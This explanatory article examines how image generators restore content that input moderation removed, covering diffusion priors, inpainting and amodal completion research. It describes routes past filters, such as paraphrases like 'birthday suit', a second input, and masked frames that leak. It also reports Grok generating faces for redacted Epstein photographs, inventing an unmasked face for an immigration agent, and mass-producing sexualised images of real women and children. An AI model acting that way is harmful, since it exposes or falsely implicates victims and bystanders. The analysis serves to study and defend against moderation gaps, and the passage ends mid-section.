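# When image and video generators put back what input moderation removed

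## How a request is screened and what the generator adds

An image generator is a computer model that produces a picture from a text description, another picture, or both. Video generators do the same with moving pictures. Companies run these models as online services, each with rules about what its pictures may show. To enforce the rules, a service can check the request before the model runs, the finished picture before the user gets it, or both.

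No request describes a whole picture. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a photo of flowers". That prompt (the text a user types) leaves the colour, shape and background open, and the model fills them in from patterns in its training data, a process called completion. A check on the request covers only what the user wrote. The model adds the rest afterwards, and some of it can be content the rules prohibit.

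### One request, stage by stage

Suppose a service prohibits pictures of candles, a harmless stand-in for content that real services prohibit, such as nudity and gore. A user types "a birthday cake with lit candles on a kitchen table".

The prompt first goes to a filter, which passes or refuses it. The filter may be a list of banned words or a classifier, a program that sorts text into allowed and prohibited. *Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Google's Imagen as generators with a text classifier in front. The filter can check only the text, because the image hasn't been generated yet.

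The service can refuse the request outright, or it can use a language model to rewrite the prompt as "a birthday cake on a kitchen table". If the user uploaded a photograph, the service can mask the candles. Refusing, rewriting and masking are all forms of input moderation. A prompt or picture that passes through moderation is a sanitised input, meaning that the service has removed the prohibited content or found none. The service knows what it removed, but it cannot yet inspect what the generator will draw in its place.

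The generator then receives the sanitised input and a random starting point. In the simplest set-up, it receives neither the moderation rules nor a record of the deleted words. Some developers build restrictions into the generator itself. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, lets an operator list concepts for the process to steer away from. This acts on the picture as it forms, and Qiu and colleagues class it separately from input moderation.

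The output check is the last stage before the service delivers the picture to the user. It is the first stage that examines the finished picture, so it can catch candles no matter how they got there. Stable Diffusion's checker compares the picture with 17 explicit concepts and returns a black image if the match is too close, so it misses prohibited content that doesn't resemble any of the 17. The picture also leaves out some facts that a rule may depend on, such as whether the person shown agreed to it.

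### From noise to picture

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes diffusion as a leading approach to generating images and video. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) showed that the basic method could produce high-quality images.

Training starts with ordinary pictures. The program takes one of them, x₀, and mixes it with random noise ε, which looks like the static on an untuned television:

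x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

As the step number t rises from 1 to 1,000, a_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0. With the settings of Ho and colleagues, the picture at the last step has about 0.6 percent of its original strength. A neural network receives the noisy mixture and the step number and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its estimate and the true noise ε over many pictures and steps.

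Generation runs in the other direction, starting from pure noise with no picture underneath. The network estimates the noise anyway, and the program subtracts a little of it, then adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. As these steps repeat, shapes appear first, followed by details.

Removing noise can turn pure noise into a picture of a cake because an estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the picture under it. When the noise covers nearly everything, the best estimate relies on what was common in the training pictures. A network that estimates noise well has therefore learned which images are likely. That knowledge, before any particular request comes in, is the generative prior, written p(x) for a picture x.

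The request c enters as a second influence. A text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers, which the network receives at each step along with the noisy picture. Bayes' rule gives the result:

p(x|c) ∝ p(c|x) · p(x)

The probability of a picture given the request is proportional to how well the request fits the picture, multiplied by how likely the picture was before the request. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) derive the steering of a diffusion model from this rule in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*. Each denoising step adds two directions, one towards pictures that are likely in general and one towards pictures that the request fits, and moves the picture along their sum. A setting called the guidance scale multiplies the second direction. Raising it gives a closer match to the request and usually less variety.

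What happens where the prompt is silent follows from comparing two candidate pictures:

p(x₁|c) / p(x₂|c) = [p(c|x₁) / p(c|x₂)] × [p(x₁) / p(x₂)]

If the request fits both equally well, the first bracket is 1 and the prior alone sets the odds. Guidance does not change the odds in this case, because it raises the first bracket to a power and 1 to any power is 1. This holds for any generator that draws pictures according to p(x|c), not only for diffusion models.

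A prompt picks out a distribution of pictures, as Zhao, Li and Berger (2024) put it in *CUPID*, and the random starting noise determines which one the user gets. They distinguish the objects that a prompt names from those that the model adds. In one case, the prompt asked for a living room with a green couch and did not mention a carpet. In some of the pictures, the model added a carpet and made it green instead of the couch. A prompt filter has to pass or refuse all of these pictures with a single decision.

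### The cake without the word "candles"

If 80 percent of the birthday cakes in the training pictures have candles, the prior odds are 4 to 1 in favour of candles. The rewriter has cut the word "candles" from the prompt, and how much its absence counts against candles depends on how people wrote the training captions.

Suppose the captions mentioned candles in one out of ten pictures that had them, and never mentioned candles that were not there. Nine tenths of the candle pictures then have captions without the word, so the first bracket is 0.9 and the odds are 3.6 to 1. That is a 78 percent chance of candles, so deleting the word barely lowers the chance from the 80 percent base rate. A user who asks for four pictures will get at least one with candles more than 99 times in 100. If the captions had mentioned candles half the time, the chance would be 67 percent, and if they had done so nine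 times out of ten, it would be 29 percent. The deletion would work completely only if the captions had mentioned candles in every picture that had them.

These figures are invented, but people do rarely caption the obvious. In *GRADE*, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) measured the variety in 720,000 images from 12 models and found strong defaults. For example, 98 percent of the cookies were round. Most real cookies are round, so some of that is accuracy. But the researchers name underspecified captions in the training data as a key reason for the low variety, and the stronger models in their sample varied less than the weaker ones. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives an example closer to the birthday cake, in which a request for "a wedding cake" may always yield a tall, tiered, white one.

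The clearest evidence that such details come from the model is an experiment that changes the model but not the prompt. *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2023) presents a method for changing a few of Stable Diffusion's internal weights so that roses are blue by default. After the edit, the prompt "a field of roses" produces blue roses. A prompt filter would have treated the request the same way before and after the edit, because the text is identical.

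In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied when the additions take shape. They trained a language model to answer questions about the final picture from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. Half of the 6,000 test questions were about details stated in the prompt, and half were about details it left out, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a" (dark green, in that case). Accuracy on the stated details was roughly level throughout, while accuracy on the unstated ones tended to rise as the picture formed. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were readable early, but textures, clothing and colours became much easier to read later. The timing is approximate, because a low early score could mean that the language model failed to decode information that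 was already there. All of these readings come after input moderation has finished.

The prior can also work against words in the prompt. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) reports that the more often a scene like "astronaut riding horse" appeared in Stable Diffusion 2.1's training data, the worse the model did at the reverse, "horse riding astronaut". A service that rewrites a prompt to request something unusual may therefore not get it.

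### Filling a masked region

Masking a photograph raises the same problem in pixels. Inpainting means generating new content for a blank region so that it fits the surroundings, and Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022), in *RePaint*, do it with a diffusion model that has had no training for the task. Let m be 1 for every pixel the program is to keep and 0 for every pixel in the hole. At each denoising step the program computes

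x_{t−1} = m · known_{t−1} + (1 − m) · generated_{t−1}

The "known" part is the user's photograph with noise added to match the current step. The "generated" part is the model's own denoised picture. The program combines the known part outside the hole with the generated part inside it, then gives the result to the model for the next step. The surroundings therefore influence the filling without changing.

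This works rather badly when done once per step. In one example, the model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that had the right texture but made no sense in that place. Lugmayr and colleagues fixed this by adding noise to the joined picture again and repeating the denoising, which gives the model several chances to make the two parts fit together. The benefit levelled off at about ten repeats.

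Lai and colleagues note that a corrupted picture may have infinitely many possible reconstructions, and the model samples among them. The completion is a recovery if it reproduces what the mask removed, and an invention if it adds something plausible that was never there. The model can invent from its prior alone, but recovery also requires a source, such as surroundings that reveal what was removed or a copy of the photograph in the training data. If a rule bans candles, a completion that shows one breaks the rule whether the candle was recovered or invented.

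### Three routes to a prohibited picture

A sanitised input can lead to candles in three ways.

(a) The removed information is still present in the input. The rewriter cut "candles", but the prompt also asked for "little flames on wax sticks". Qiu and colleagues give the example "a person in a birthday suit", which contains no word for nudity. They find that input moderation handles synonyms and paraphrases poorly. In a masked photograph, an outline or a shadow can still show what was removed.

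(b) Another input can contain what the prompt leaves out. For example, the prompt might read "put this on a kitchen table" while the uploaded photograph shows a cake with candles. A filter that checks only the text would find nothing to block. It therefore makes sense to check the picture and prompt together, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists such a check among its safety layers.

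(c) The generative prior supplies it. For example, given the prompt "a birthday cake" and no photograph, the generator adds candles because birthday cakes usually have them.

The prior plays some part in all three routes, since "birthday suit" produces nudity only in a model that has learned what the phrase means. A workable test is to imagine a careful person who can see every input but has never seen the generator's output. If that person can find the prohibited content in the sanitised prompt or picture alone, the route is (a). If they need another input to find it, the route is (b). If they could at most guess, it is (c). Some cases involve more than one route. Zaleska and colleagues mention that "USA President" consistently gives Donald Trump. The phrase narrows the field to a few dozen people, which is (a), and the prior determines which of them appears, which is (c).

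A better text filter can block much of route (a), and a filter that reads all the inputs together can block much of route (b). Input filtering can't block route (c) because the input contains nothing to detect.

### The argument

The case against relying on input moderation alone is short:

1. Input moderation has access only to the input.
2. The generator adds content that the input does not contain.
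3. Some of the added content is prohibited.
4. Therefore input moderation alone lets some prohibited pictures through.

Premise 1 is true by definition, and the examples of the roses and cookies are enough to establish premise 2. Premise 3 is a factual claim about real generators and rules, so harmless examples cannot show whether it is true.

The argument also needs the premise that the filter passes at least some prompts that can produce a prohibited picture. A filter has no access to the picture a prompt is about to produce, but its operator can look at pictures the same prompt produced earlier. After seeing a hundred birthday cakes, most of them with candles, the operator could ban the words "birthday cake". That would close route (c) for cakes, but it would also refuse everyone who would have received a cake without candles, which is called a wrongful block. A filter that refused every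 prompt would let nothing through. Any service that people use probably passes some prompts that can produce a prohibited picture.

With that added, the conclusion follows, but it is weak. "Some" could mean one picture in three or one in ten million, and a service might reasonably tolerate the second. The premises don't specify the conditional risk, which is the probability that a given input yields a prohibited output once it is passed to the generator, so we can't tell from them which case applies.

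## Amodal completion in people and in diffusion models

People who look at a cat behind a picket fence see one cat, even though only strips of it are visible. Nanay (2018), in *The Importance of Amodal Completion in Everyday Perception*, uses this example to explain amodal completion, the mind's representation of parts of an object that the senses receive nothing from. Computer scientists use the same name for the task of drawing the hidden part of an object in a photograph. Their programs remove whatever is in the way and let a diffusion model fill the gap, which is close to what happens when a service masks part of a picture. The pictures in this research show harmless subjects, and researchers have measured what the model puts in the gap.

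### How people see a whole cat

Experimental research on amodal completion began around 1951 with the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte, according to Gerbino (2020) in *Amodal Completion Revisited*. In the tunnel effect, one of Michotte's examples, an object slides behind a screen and comes out on the other side, and viewers perceive one unbroken movement. "Amodal" here means that the hidden part of the movement has no colour or other visible quality. In a passage quoted by Shipley and Kellman (1992) in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects and Illusory Figures*, Michotte and two colleagues called the completion "neither an inference nor a projection of some mental image".

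In Michotte's best-known demonstration, a pencil covers the middle of a drawn triangle whose sides have a gap or a kink halfway up. The sides then look straight and unbroken, even to the person who has just covered the gap or kink. He concluded that when the arrangement of the visible parts conflicts with experience, the arrangement determines what people see.

Infants complete objects too. *Infant perception of object unity from translatory motion in depth* describes an experiment in which Kellman and Spelke showed 16-week-olds an object with its centre covered and its two visible ends moving sideways together. After the infants lost interest in this display, they showed no renewed interest in a whole, uncovered object, which suggests that they had seen the two ends as parts of one object.

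The Italian psychologist Gaetano Kanizsa used "amodal completion" for a process that starts when a shape looks incomplete. His famous figure consists of three black discs, each with a wedge cut out, and three V-shaped lines between them. Viewers see whole discs and a whole outlined triangle, partly covered by a white triangle that isn't drawn. Kanizsa thought that completing the discs produces the white triangle.

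Gerbino doubts that the pieces have to look incomplete for amodal completion to occur. A square looks complete on its own, but five red squares can look like the visible parts of a capital E, a tall rectangle or several less familiar shapes, depending on where black rectangles are placed against them.

Kellman and Shipley proposed a rule in 1991 for which visible edges join up behind a cover. Extend both edges in straight lines. They are "relatable" if the lines meet behind the cover and the path from one edge to the other bends by no more than a right angle. To put this in a formula, draw a perpendicular at the end of each edge and continue the two perpendiculars until they cross. If r is the length of the shorter one, R the length of the longer one and φ the angle between them, the edges are relatable when

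0 ≤ R cos φ ≤ r

The left half limits the bend to 90 degrees. The right half requires the extended lines to meet ahead of both edges. With r = 2 and R = 3, an angle of 60 degrees gives 1.5 and the edges join, but an angle of 30 degrees gives 2.6 and they don't, because they are too far out of line for such a slight bend.

Shipley and Kellman tested the rule on 20 students, who saw four corners sticking out from behind a cover and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the corners looked like parts of one figure. When the edges were parallel and in line, the average rating was 8.9, and shifting one side by a third of a degree of visual angle cut it to 3.0. When the edges were tilted about 25 degrees to each other, the same shift raised the rating from 3.8 to 4.7, as the rule predicts. Across all the displays, including a matching set of illusory figures, relatable edges averaged 5.4 and unrelatable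 ones 2.4.

The relatability rule has exceptions. Tse (1999) argues in *Complete mergeability and amodal completion* that relatability is neither necessary nor sufficient for completion, and Van Lier (1999) cites cases where it predicts a different shape from the one people see.

Completion also extends into depth, where it can go badly wrong. Half of a hollow ball, seen from its round side, looks like a whole ball. *The illusion of absence* reports that when viewers balance such a shell on a finger, they still see a full ball, even though they can feel and know that it is empty, and the finger seems shorter. Magicians use the effect to make one ball appear to turn into two. In *Never Repeat the Same Trick Twice*, Ekroll, De Bruyckere and colleagues (2018) compared four tricks of this kind with four that rely on misdirecting attention. As they had predicted, the completion tricks kept much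 more of their power to deceive when people watched them again.

### Recovery and invention

Gerbino calls it "deeply wrong" to define amodal completion as the perception of an object's hidden parts. No light from those parts reaches the eye, so perceiving them would be extrasensory. The visible part suggests a model of the object, and people complete that model, which may not match the actual object.

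A program that completes photographs is in the same position: it may recover what was covered or invent something plausible in its place.

In Michotte's triangle, a pencil covers part of the drawing and leaves the tip and the two lower corners visible. The visible parts rule out a circle, but the sides could be straight, kinked or broken by a gap. Viewers see straight sides in every case. They have recovered the hidden part if the drawn sides are straight, but have invented what they see there if the sides have a gap. The triangle looks the same to them either way, so finding out which happened requires looking under the pencil as well as examining the completion.

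The limit applies even to a perfect program. Suppose a photograph shows a dog's head above a wall, and in 80 percent of photographs like it the dog is sitting, while in the other 20 percent it is standing. A program that always draws the more likely posture will be right 80 percent of the time, and more training cannot improve on that. A diffusion model samples instead of always choosing the most likely picture, so if it has learned the proportions exactly, it will be right in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 percent of cases. More evidence about this dog, such as its shadow or a second photograph, could raise both figures.

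### How a program completes an object

The obvious method has three steps: find the visible part of the object, estimate its full outline, and generate the missing pixels inside that outline. *Using Diffusion Priors for Video Amodal Segmentation* (Chen, Ramanan and Khurana, 2024) applies this method to video. Existing programs mark the object's visible pixels in each frame and estimate how far everything is from the camera, since whatever hides an object must be nearer than the object itself. One diffusion model uses this information to estimate the full outlines, and a second generates the missing pixels inside them. To train the second model on examples with known answers, the researchers took objects that were more than 95 percent visible and artificially covered parts of them.

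They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the total area the two covered. On scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, the full outlines averaged 77 out of 100, only a modest gain over the 68 that the visible part scores without any completion. For the hidden part alone, the average was 55, against 43 for the next best method. Keeping the best of three attempts raised the 55 to 60, which fits the researchers' view that several completions are plausible for the same visible part.

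Xu, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *Amodal Completion via Progressive Mixed Context Diffusion*, skip the second step because so many outlines are possible. Their program identifies the objects in a photograph, works out which are in front of the target, and blanks out only those. A version of Stable Diffusion made for inpainting, prompted with the target's category, then fills the blank. If something still covers the target, the program repeats the process.

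The method was tested on 3,000 objects, each 20 to 80 percent hidden by other objects pasted on top. People who compared its results with those of three earlier methods preferred it in 90.9 percent of 110 cases. Even deciding whether an object is complete was hard. An automatic check was right for 70 of 100 test objects, and a majority vote of three people for 83.

*Open-World Amodal Appearance Completion* (Ao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user name the target in words, including indirect ones such as "the mammal in this image". A language-guided program finds the visible part, a second program identifies which neighbouring regions are in front of it, and an inpainting model fills in those regions over up to three rounds. The test used 2,379 photographs with real occlusions and 553 kinds of object. The 180 participants were shown four completions of each object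 and chose the one from this method 41.86 percent of the time. Pix2gestalt, a diffusion model trained specifically for amodal completion, came second with 27.95 percent.

The method of Xu and colleagues got only 14.41 percent. It produced no completion for 45.5 percent of the images, at least partly because it works from a fixed list of categories. The new method failed completely on 4.1 percent.

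These votes measure which picture looked most realistic to participants, not whether it recovered what was hidden, because nobody knows what was behind the covers in those photographs. Ao and colleagues report one completion that shows a standing dog where the surroundings implied a sitting one. A voter can notice that kind of error, but not a sitting dog with the wrong markings. Tests with pasted covers can measure recovery, because the original picture still exists.

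Neighbouring frames of a video often show the covered part of an object from another angle, as Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *TACO*. They trained a video diffusion model on roughly 200,000 pairs of clips, one with an artificial cover and one without, starting with easy cases and moving on to objects that stay partly covered throughout. The model processes 14 frames together. On the harder test set, its outlines scored 92.4, against 83.7 for pix2gestalt, which handles each frame separately. The model can recover a covered part from another frame, but has to invent it if no frame shows it. If a service masks something in most frames of an uploaded video but misses a few, the missed frames still show the generator what was masked.

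The newest of these methods, from Yun and Yang (2026), *Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion*, adds a language model that can also read pictures. A small model first checks whether the object needs much completion. If it does, GPT-4o suggests three possible sizes for the whole object and writes a description of the hidden part. Stable Diffusion tries the smallest size first and moves to a larger one if the drawn object touches the edge.

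On a set of everyday photographs with full outlines drawn by people, plain inpainting scored 74.77. Limiting the hole to one estimated size raised the score to 85.64. Adding the description left it at 85.60, and trying several sizes brought it to 86.31. Nearly all of the gain came from making the hole smaller, though a score based on outlines doesn't measure whether the description improved the colours or the pose. When the hole was much larger than the hidden part, the model tended to draw extra objects in the leftover space. A service that masks generously to be safe may cause the same problem.

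### Objects that usually appear together

If a program removes the hand from a photograph of a hand holding a cup, an inpainting model asked to complete the cup often draws a different hand, because cups in photographs rarely appear without support. Xu and colleagues call this co-occurrence bias. As in the birthday cake example, the program removes one thing and the generative prior supplies another of the same kind.

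A test of this bias used 100 covered objects in ordinary photographs. Half were covered by the kind of thing that most often appears with them, and half by something else. Without any correction for the bias, the program completed 72 percent of the objects covered by their most common companion and 90 percent of the others.

To correct this, the program starts the denoising with only the visible part of the object, on a plain grey background. Partway through, often at about step 20 of 50, it moves the half-formed object back into the original scene, with the covering objects removed, and finishes the picture. This raised the success rate from 72 to 90 percent when the covering object was one that usually appears with the partly hidden object. For other covering objects, the rate changed little, from 90 to 88 percent.

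The 18-point difference is nine pictures, and a completion can fail even if the hand doesn't return. But a correction for co-occurrence helped only where co-occurrence was strong, so the bias probably explains most of the gap. In a separate test on 55 images, replacing the original background with grey raised the success rate by 20 percent, and replacing it with a forest lowered the rate by 16 percent.

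The correction isn't a general improvement, though. On the photographs of Ao and colleagues, which were not selected for this problem, participants chose the uncorrected version slightly more often (15.78 percent against 14.41). The correction also fails in some cases it was meant to fix. The model can still bring back something to cast a shadow that remains on the object, or something to ride for a person in a riding pose. The shadow and the pose are evidence left in the image after the removal, so these cases belong to route (a). With a bare cup, the model can use only its knowledge of cups, which is route (c).

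A language model can add the same bias one stage earlier. When GPT-4o could see the cover, it tended to describe it along with the target, and the generator drew it again. Yun and Yang mostly fixed this by masking the covers before GPT-4o saw the picture. Even then, it described one woman as "holding a microphone" when the picture contained no microphone. A filter that checked only the user's request would miss the microphone, but a second filter on the finished prompt could catch it before the generator starts.

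### Whole objects in full view

Inpainting models also tend to draw objects unobstructed. In *Tuning-Free Amodal Segmentation via the Occlusion-Free Bias of Inpainting Models*, Lee, Benes and Yeh (2026) give the example of a model that added a tree to a photograph containing a fence. The model put the tree in front of the fence, though it could have stood behind. They call this tendency the occlusion-free bias, where occlusion means one object covering another.

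They illustrate the bias but don't count how often it occurs, and the rest of their evidence is indirect. They built a method that has an inpainting model complete a partly covered object and then outlines the result. If such models often drew something in front of the object, the outlines would be missing pieces. The outlines averaged 71.0 across five datasets, compared with 65.7 for pix2gestalt, even though the new method needed no training and pix2gestalt was trained on more than 800,000 examples. The new method's lead was largest on street scenes, where it scored 60.4 to pix2gestalt's 39.2. Pix2gestalt scored higher on the two datasets most similar to its training examples.

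That is decent evidence about objects on their own. However, the method replaces the object's surroundings with a blur in matching colours before the model starts, so the scores are weaker evidence about busy scenes, where the model may well cover a cup with a new hand. The two biases are compatible if the model draws whatever it adds as a complete object, such as the hand in front of the cup or a tree in front of a fence. If that is right, a model that fills a masked area over a person's face will tend to draw an uncovered face rather than a scarf or a raised hand.

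### How far the comparison with people goes

Kanizsa proposed that completing the discs produces the white triangle. *Seeing what is not there* (2026) reports a similar link in networks that detect objects. Networks trained to outline the hidden parts of objects found more illusory shapes than networks trained only on the visible parts. The difference was 9.7 percentage points after the researchers trained both kinds with boxes drawn around the whole object. None of the networks reported a shape in any of 123 control images. Because these networks detect objects and do not generate images, the result is only indirect evidence about diffusion models.

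People and diffusion models probably complete a hidden area differently when the visible edges around it suggest one shape and familiarity suggests another. When a cover completely hides one square of a checkerboard, people see the neighbouring squares continue behind it and form a cross, according to Gerbino. They don't see the missing square. A diffusion model trained on thousands of checkerboards would be more likely to draw the square.

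People can also complete a hidden object without filling in its details. Someone who sees a face half hidden by a door knows there is a second eye and can imagine it. *From Michotte Until Today* separates this imagining from amodal completion, which contains no brightness, colour or texture and may stay vague. A diffusion model has to give every pixel a colour, so drawing the second eye also fixes whether it is open and where it is looking. These details may not match the person. *PHAC* (2026), on completing partly covered people, warns that some related methods produce an appearance typical of their training data instead of the person in the picture.

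People usually also know that the hidden part is hidden. Anyone looking at the cat can see the fence and walk round it, and the viewers with the half ball on their finger knew that it was empty even though it looked full. One exception is an illusion in which the space behind a cover looks convincingly empty. *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks* (Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll, 2020) reports that participants found tricks based on this illusion very hard to work out, even after repeated viewings.

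A generated picture no longer contains the fence. The cat's generated flank is as sharp as its real head, and a viewer sees both in the same way. The head may also have changed, because some methods, including that of Lee and colleagues, let the model alter visible pixels. The program has a record of the region it filled and could include it with the picture. The files that Ao and colleagues produce have an extra channel, but it marks where the object ends, not which part of it the model generated. Their last step blends the generated and original parts so that no seam shows.

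## Photo editing and the redacted Epstein photographs

On 30 January 2026 the US Department of Justice released more than three million pages of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Epstein Files Transparency Act requires the department to redact anything that could identify victims, and many of the photographs have black boxes over people's faces. Within days, users of the social network X asked Grok, an AI chatbot that replies to posts there, to show the faces. One of these posts received more than 17.6 million views, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026).

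The Justice Department had redacted these pictures before anyone uploaded them to X. But Grok still received a photograph with part of it hidden, as a generator does whenever a service masks part of an upload. Users then asked Grok to fill in the hidden part.

### What Grok did

Bellingcat, an investigative collective, searched X and found at least 20 photographs that users had tried to uncover this way. Landymore reports in *Creeps Are Using Grok to Unblur Children’s Faces in the Epstein Files* that many of them showed children and young women with their faces covered and their bodies visible. Bellingcat published its findings on 10 February, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026). It reviewed 31 requests made between 30 January and 5 February, and Grok generated images in reply to 27. Bellingcat called some of the images "believable" and others "comically bad".

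The 31 requests are only those Bellingcat found, so they don't give a general rate for Grok, but they do show that X had no dependable barrier against this kind of edit. That is surprising, because X had just tightened its rules. In January, after users had flooded the site with sexualised edits of real people, it limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers and then promised stronger safeguards.

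Published accounts of the refusals differ somewhat. Landymore mentions one reply that the victims were anonymous as a matter of standard practice, and another that deblurring or editing images was beyond Grok's abilities. Grok can in fact edit images, though it could not deblur these faces. In an interview covered in CP24's *AI tool on X creating fake images related to Epstein files* (2026), Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's director of research, said that Grok ignored one request and turned down two because the users had no premium subscription. Those two refusals were unrelated to what the photographs showed.

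Bellingcat then wrote to X about the images. X did not answer, but Grok's behaviour changed. It did not respond to 14 of 16 requests, and in other cases it produced a completely different image. When a user complained, Grok replied that the Justice Department had redacted the identities of minors and that it could not uncover them for ethical and legal reasons. X has not explained the change. It may have added a prompt filter, a check on uploaded photographs or new instructions to the model, and a chatbot's account of its own reasons is poor evidence for any of these.

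### Black boxes, blurs and coarse pixels

Users often asked Grok to "unblur" the faces, but they were covered by black boxes, not blurred. Fiorella said that Grok "has no way of knowing what's actually hidden" and guesses from other clues in the picture.

Suppose two unredacted photographs are identical except for the face. Painting the box over either face gives the same redacted picture, which fits both photographs equally well. By the ratio given earlier, the relative probability of the two faces then depends only on the generative prior. The rest of the photograph still matters because the prior covers whole pictures, and a toddler's face on an adult's body is unlikely. Hair, hands and clothing can narrow down the person's age or skin colour, but they rarely identify one person.

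A blur works differently, because it mixes neighbouring pixels together and the mixture still depends on the face. Take a row of four pixels with brightness 0, 8, 2 and 6. The first lies outside the blurred area, so its value is known. A simple blur replaces each of the other three with the average of itself and its original left-hand neighbour, which gives 4, 5 and 4. Anyone who knows the method can undo it from left to right:

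2 × 4 − 0 = 8
2 × 5 − 8 = 2
2 × 4 − 2 = 6

Rounding makes it harder to reverse a blur. If each blurred value is off by half a unit, the last recovered pixel can be off by three units. Even so, *Privacy Blur* (2025) reports that blurring keeps almost all the information about a face, and presents an attack that approximately reverses the rounded, repeated blurs of standard software.

Pixelation, also called a mosaic, replaces each block of pixels with a single colour. If a block of two pixels has an average brightness of 5, the originals could have been 8 and 2, 5 and 5, or many other pairs, and no calculation can recover which. *Privacy Blur* finds that cropping can't be reversed, and neither can pixelation with the right settings.

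But a person can be identified without reconstructing the face. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) describes neural networks trained on faces blurred with YouTube's tool. Given a blurred face, they picked the right person out of 40 more than half the time, compared with 2.5 percent for random guessing. Choosing among 40 known people takes fairly little information, and blurring leaves enough of it, whereas a black box leaves none in the area it covers.

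### Many sharp faces from the same few pixels

A program called PULSE made the gap between a sharp face and a correct one easy to see. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, turned pictures of 16 by 16 pixels into faces of 1,024 by 1,024, so that each pixel of the input stood for 4,096 in the output. The program predates the current diffusion models. It relies on StyleGAN, an earlier kind of face generator that converts a list of random numbers z into a face G(z), and it searches for a z that satisfies

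‖DS(G(z)) − I‖ ≤ ε

Here, I is the small input picture, DS shrinks a picture to that size, and ε is a small tolerance. The search starts from a random z. The program shrinks the resulting face, measures how far it is from the input, and adjusts z to reduce the difference. It repeats this 100 times, which takes about five seconds. It only considers values of z for which StyleGAN tends to produce realistic faces.

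Different starting points produce visibly different faces, all of which shrink to the same 256 pixels. Without the original photograph, any of them could be the right one. Earlier methods were trained to minimise the average error per pixel, which is lowest for an average of all the faces that fit. That average looks blurry, so viewers can at least tell that the details are unknown.

PULSE can produce faces that look about as good as real photographs, so a picture's quality doesn't warn viewers when it shows the wrong person. In an easier test, with an output of 128 by 128 pixels, 40 people rated pictures from 1 to 5. PULSE's faces averaged 3.60, compared with 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs. On an automatic measure of naturalness, where lower is better, its largest faces scored 2.47 and the real photographs 3.90.

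The prior also affects the race of the people who appear. Menon and colleagues noticed a bias in PULSE's results on photographs from outside their test set. Changing the search made no apparent difference, so they concluded that StyleGAN itself probably favours white faces. They cite a study in which 72.6 percent of the faces generated by StyleGAN were white.

Duke University said in *Artificial Intelligence Makes Blurry Faces Look More Than 60 Times Sharper* (2020) that nobody could use PULSE to identify people from security footage. A note in the *PULSE* repository on GitHub calls such identification "impossible" because the faces PULSE produces belong to people who do not exist. This is true of the output, but a program that compares the low-resolution input with a list of known faces may still identify the person, as the experiment with YouTube's blur suggests.

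Newer programs have the same limit. *IConFace* (2026) explains that a program that has learned what faces look like across the general population can produce a plausible face, but can't determine which traits were there before the damage. *Reference-Guided Identity Preserving Face Restoration* (2025) compared its own program with others on faces that were almost unrecognisable. In most cases, nearly all the others produced a visibly different person. Its own program came very close to the true face because it also received other photographs of the same person, and adding more photographs improved the result further. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) similarly reports that a system that already holds a person's identity outperforms ordinary models by a wider margin as the input gets worse.

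In these cases a second input supplies the missing information, which is route (b). This is useful for someone repairing a bad photograph of a relative. It would not help a stranger identify the person behind a black box, because the stranger would first need to supply photographs of that person. Given photographs of the wrong person, the program would probably draw that person's face just as convincingly.

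### Harm from a true face and from a false one

A picture exposes a person whose face is covered only if it shows the true face or something very close to it. In the terms used for amodal completion, the picture has to recover the face. DW describes the faces that Grok produced as fabricated, so they probably exposed nobody.

The released files themselves exposed Epstein's victims, with no image generator needed. Six months after the release, DW's *Epstein files* (2026) found dozens of files that still contained names, faces, email addresses or other details that could identify survivors, witnesses and informants. In one transcript, the department had redacted a survivor's name on every page except the last, where a lawyer thanked her by name. Survivors whose details became public have described harassment and physical threats.

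An invented face can contribute to a false accusation. In January 2026 a masked US immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis. X users asked Grok to remove the mask from frames of a bystander's video, and Grok made up a face. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) found that people then spread the images along with the name of a man who had no part in the shooting. A gun shop owner in Missouri has that name and resembles the invented face. He said he had never been to Minnesota, and Meta removed his personal Facebook account. It isn't clear whether the face led people to the name or only made the name more convincing.

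Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR (2026) that AI enhancement tends to produce facial details that look clear but may be worthless for identification. An invented face can also resemble real people by chance. If it resembles one American adult in a million, it resembles more than 250 of them.

Sexualised edits also need only invention, but here the face is real and the model makes up the body under the clothes. The user uploads a photograph of someone recognisable, and that person is harmed because others recognise the face, whether or not the body is accurate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger,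 Freedman and Thompson, 2026) puts the number showing women at 1.8 million or more.

X could therefore argue that Grok's guesses at the Epstein photographs revealed no identities, but the guesses could still cause other harms. DW warns that the invented faces create false leads and risk hurting the victims further. A stranger who looks like one of those faces could also end up in the shop owner's position.

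### Comparing the output with the input

A check for undone redactions is harder to build than one for candles, because the edited picture may show a person with an ordinary face, which breaks no rule.

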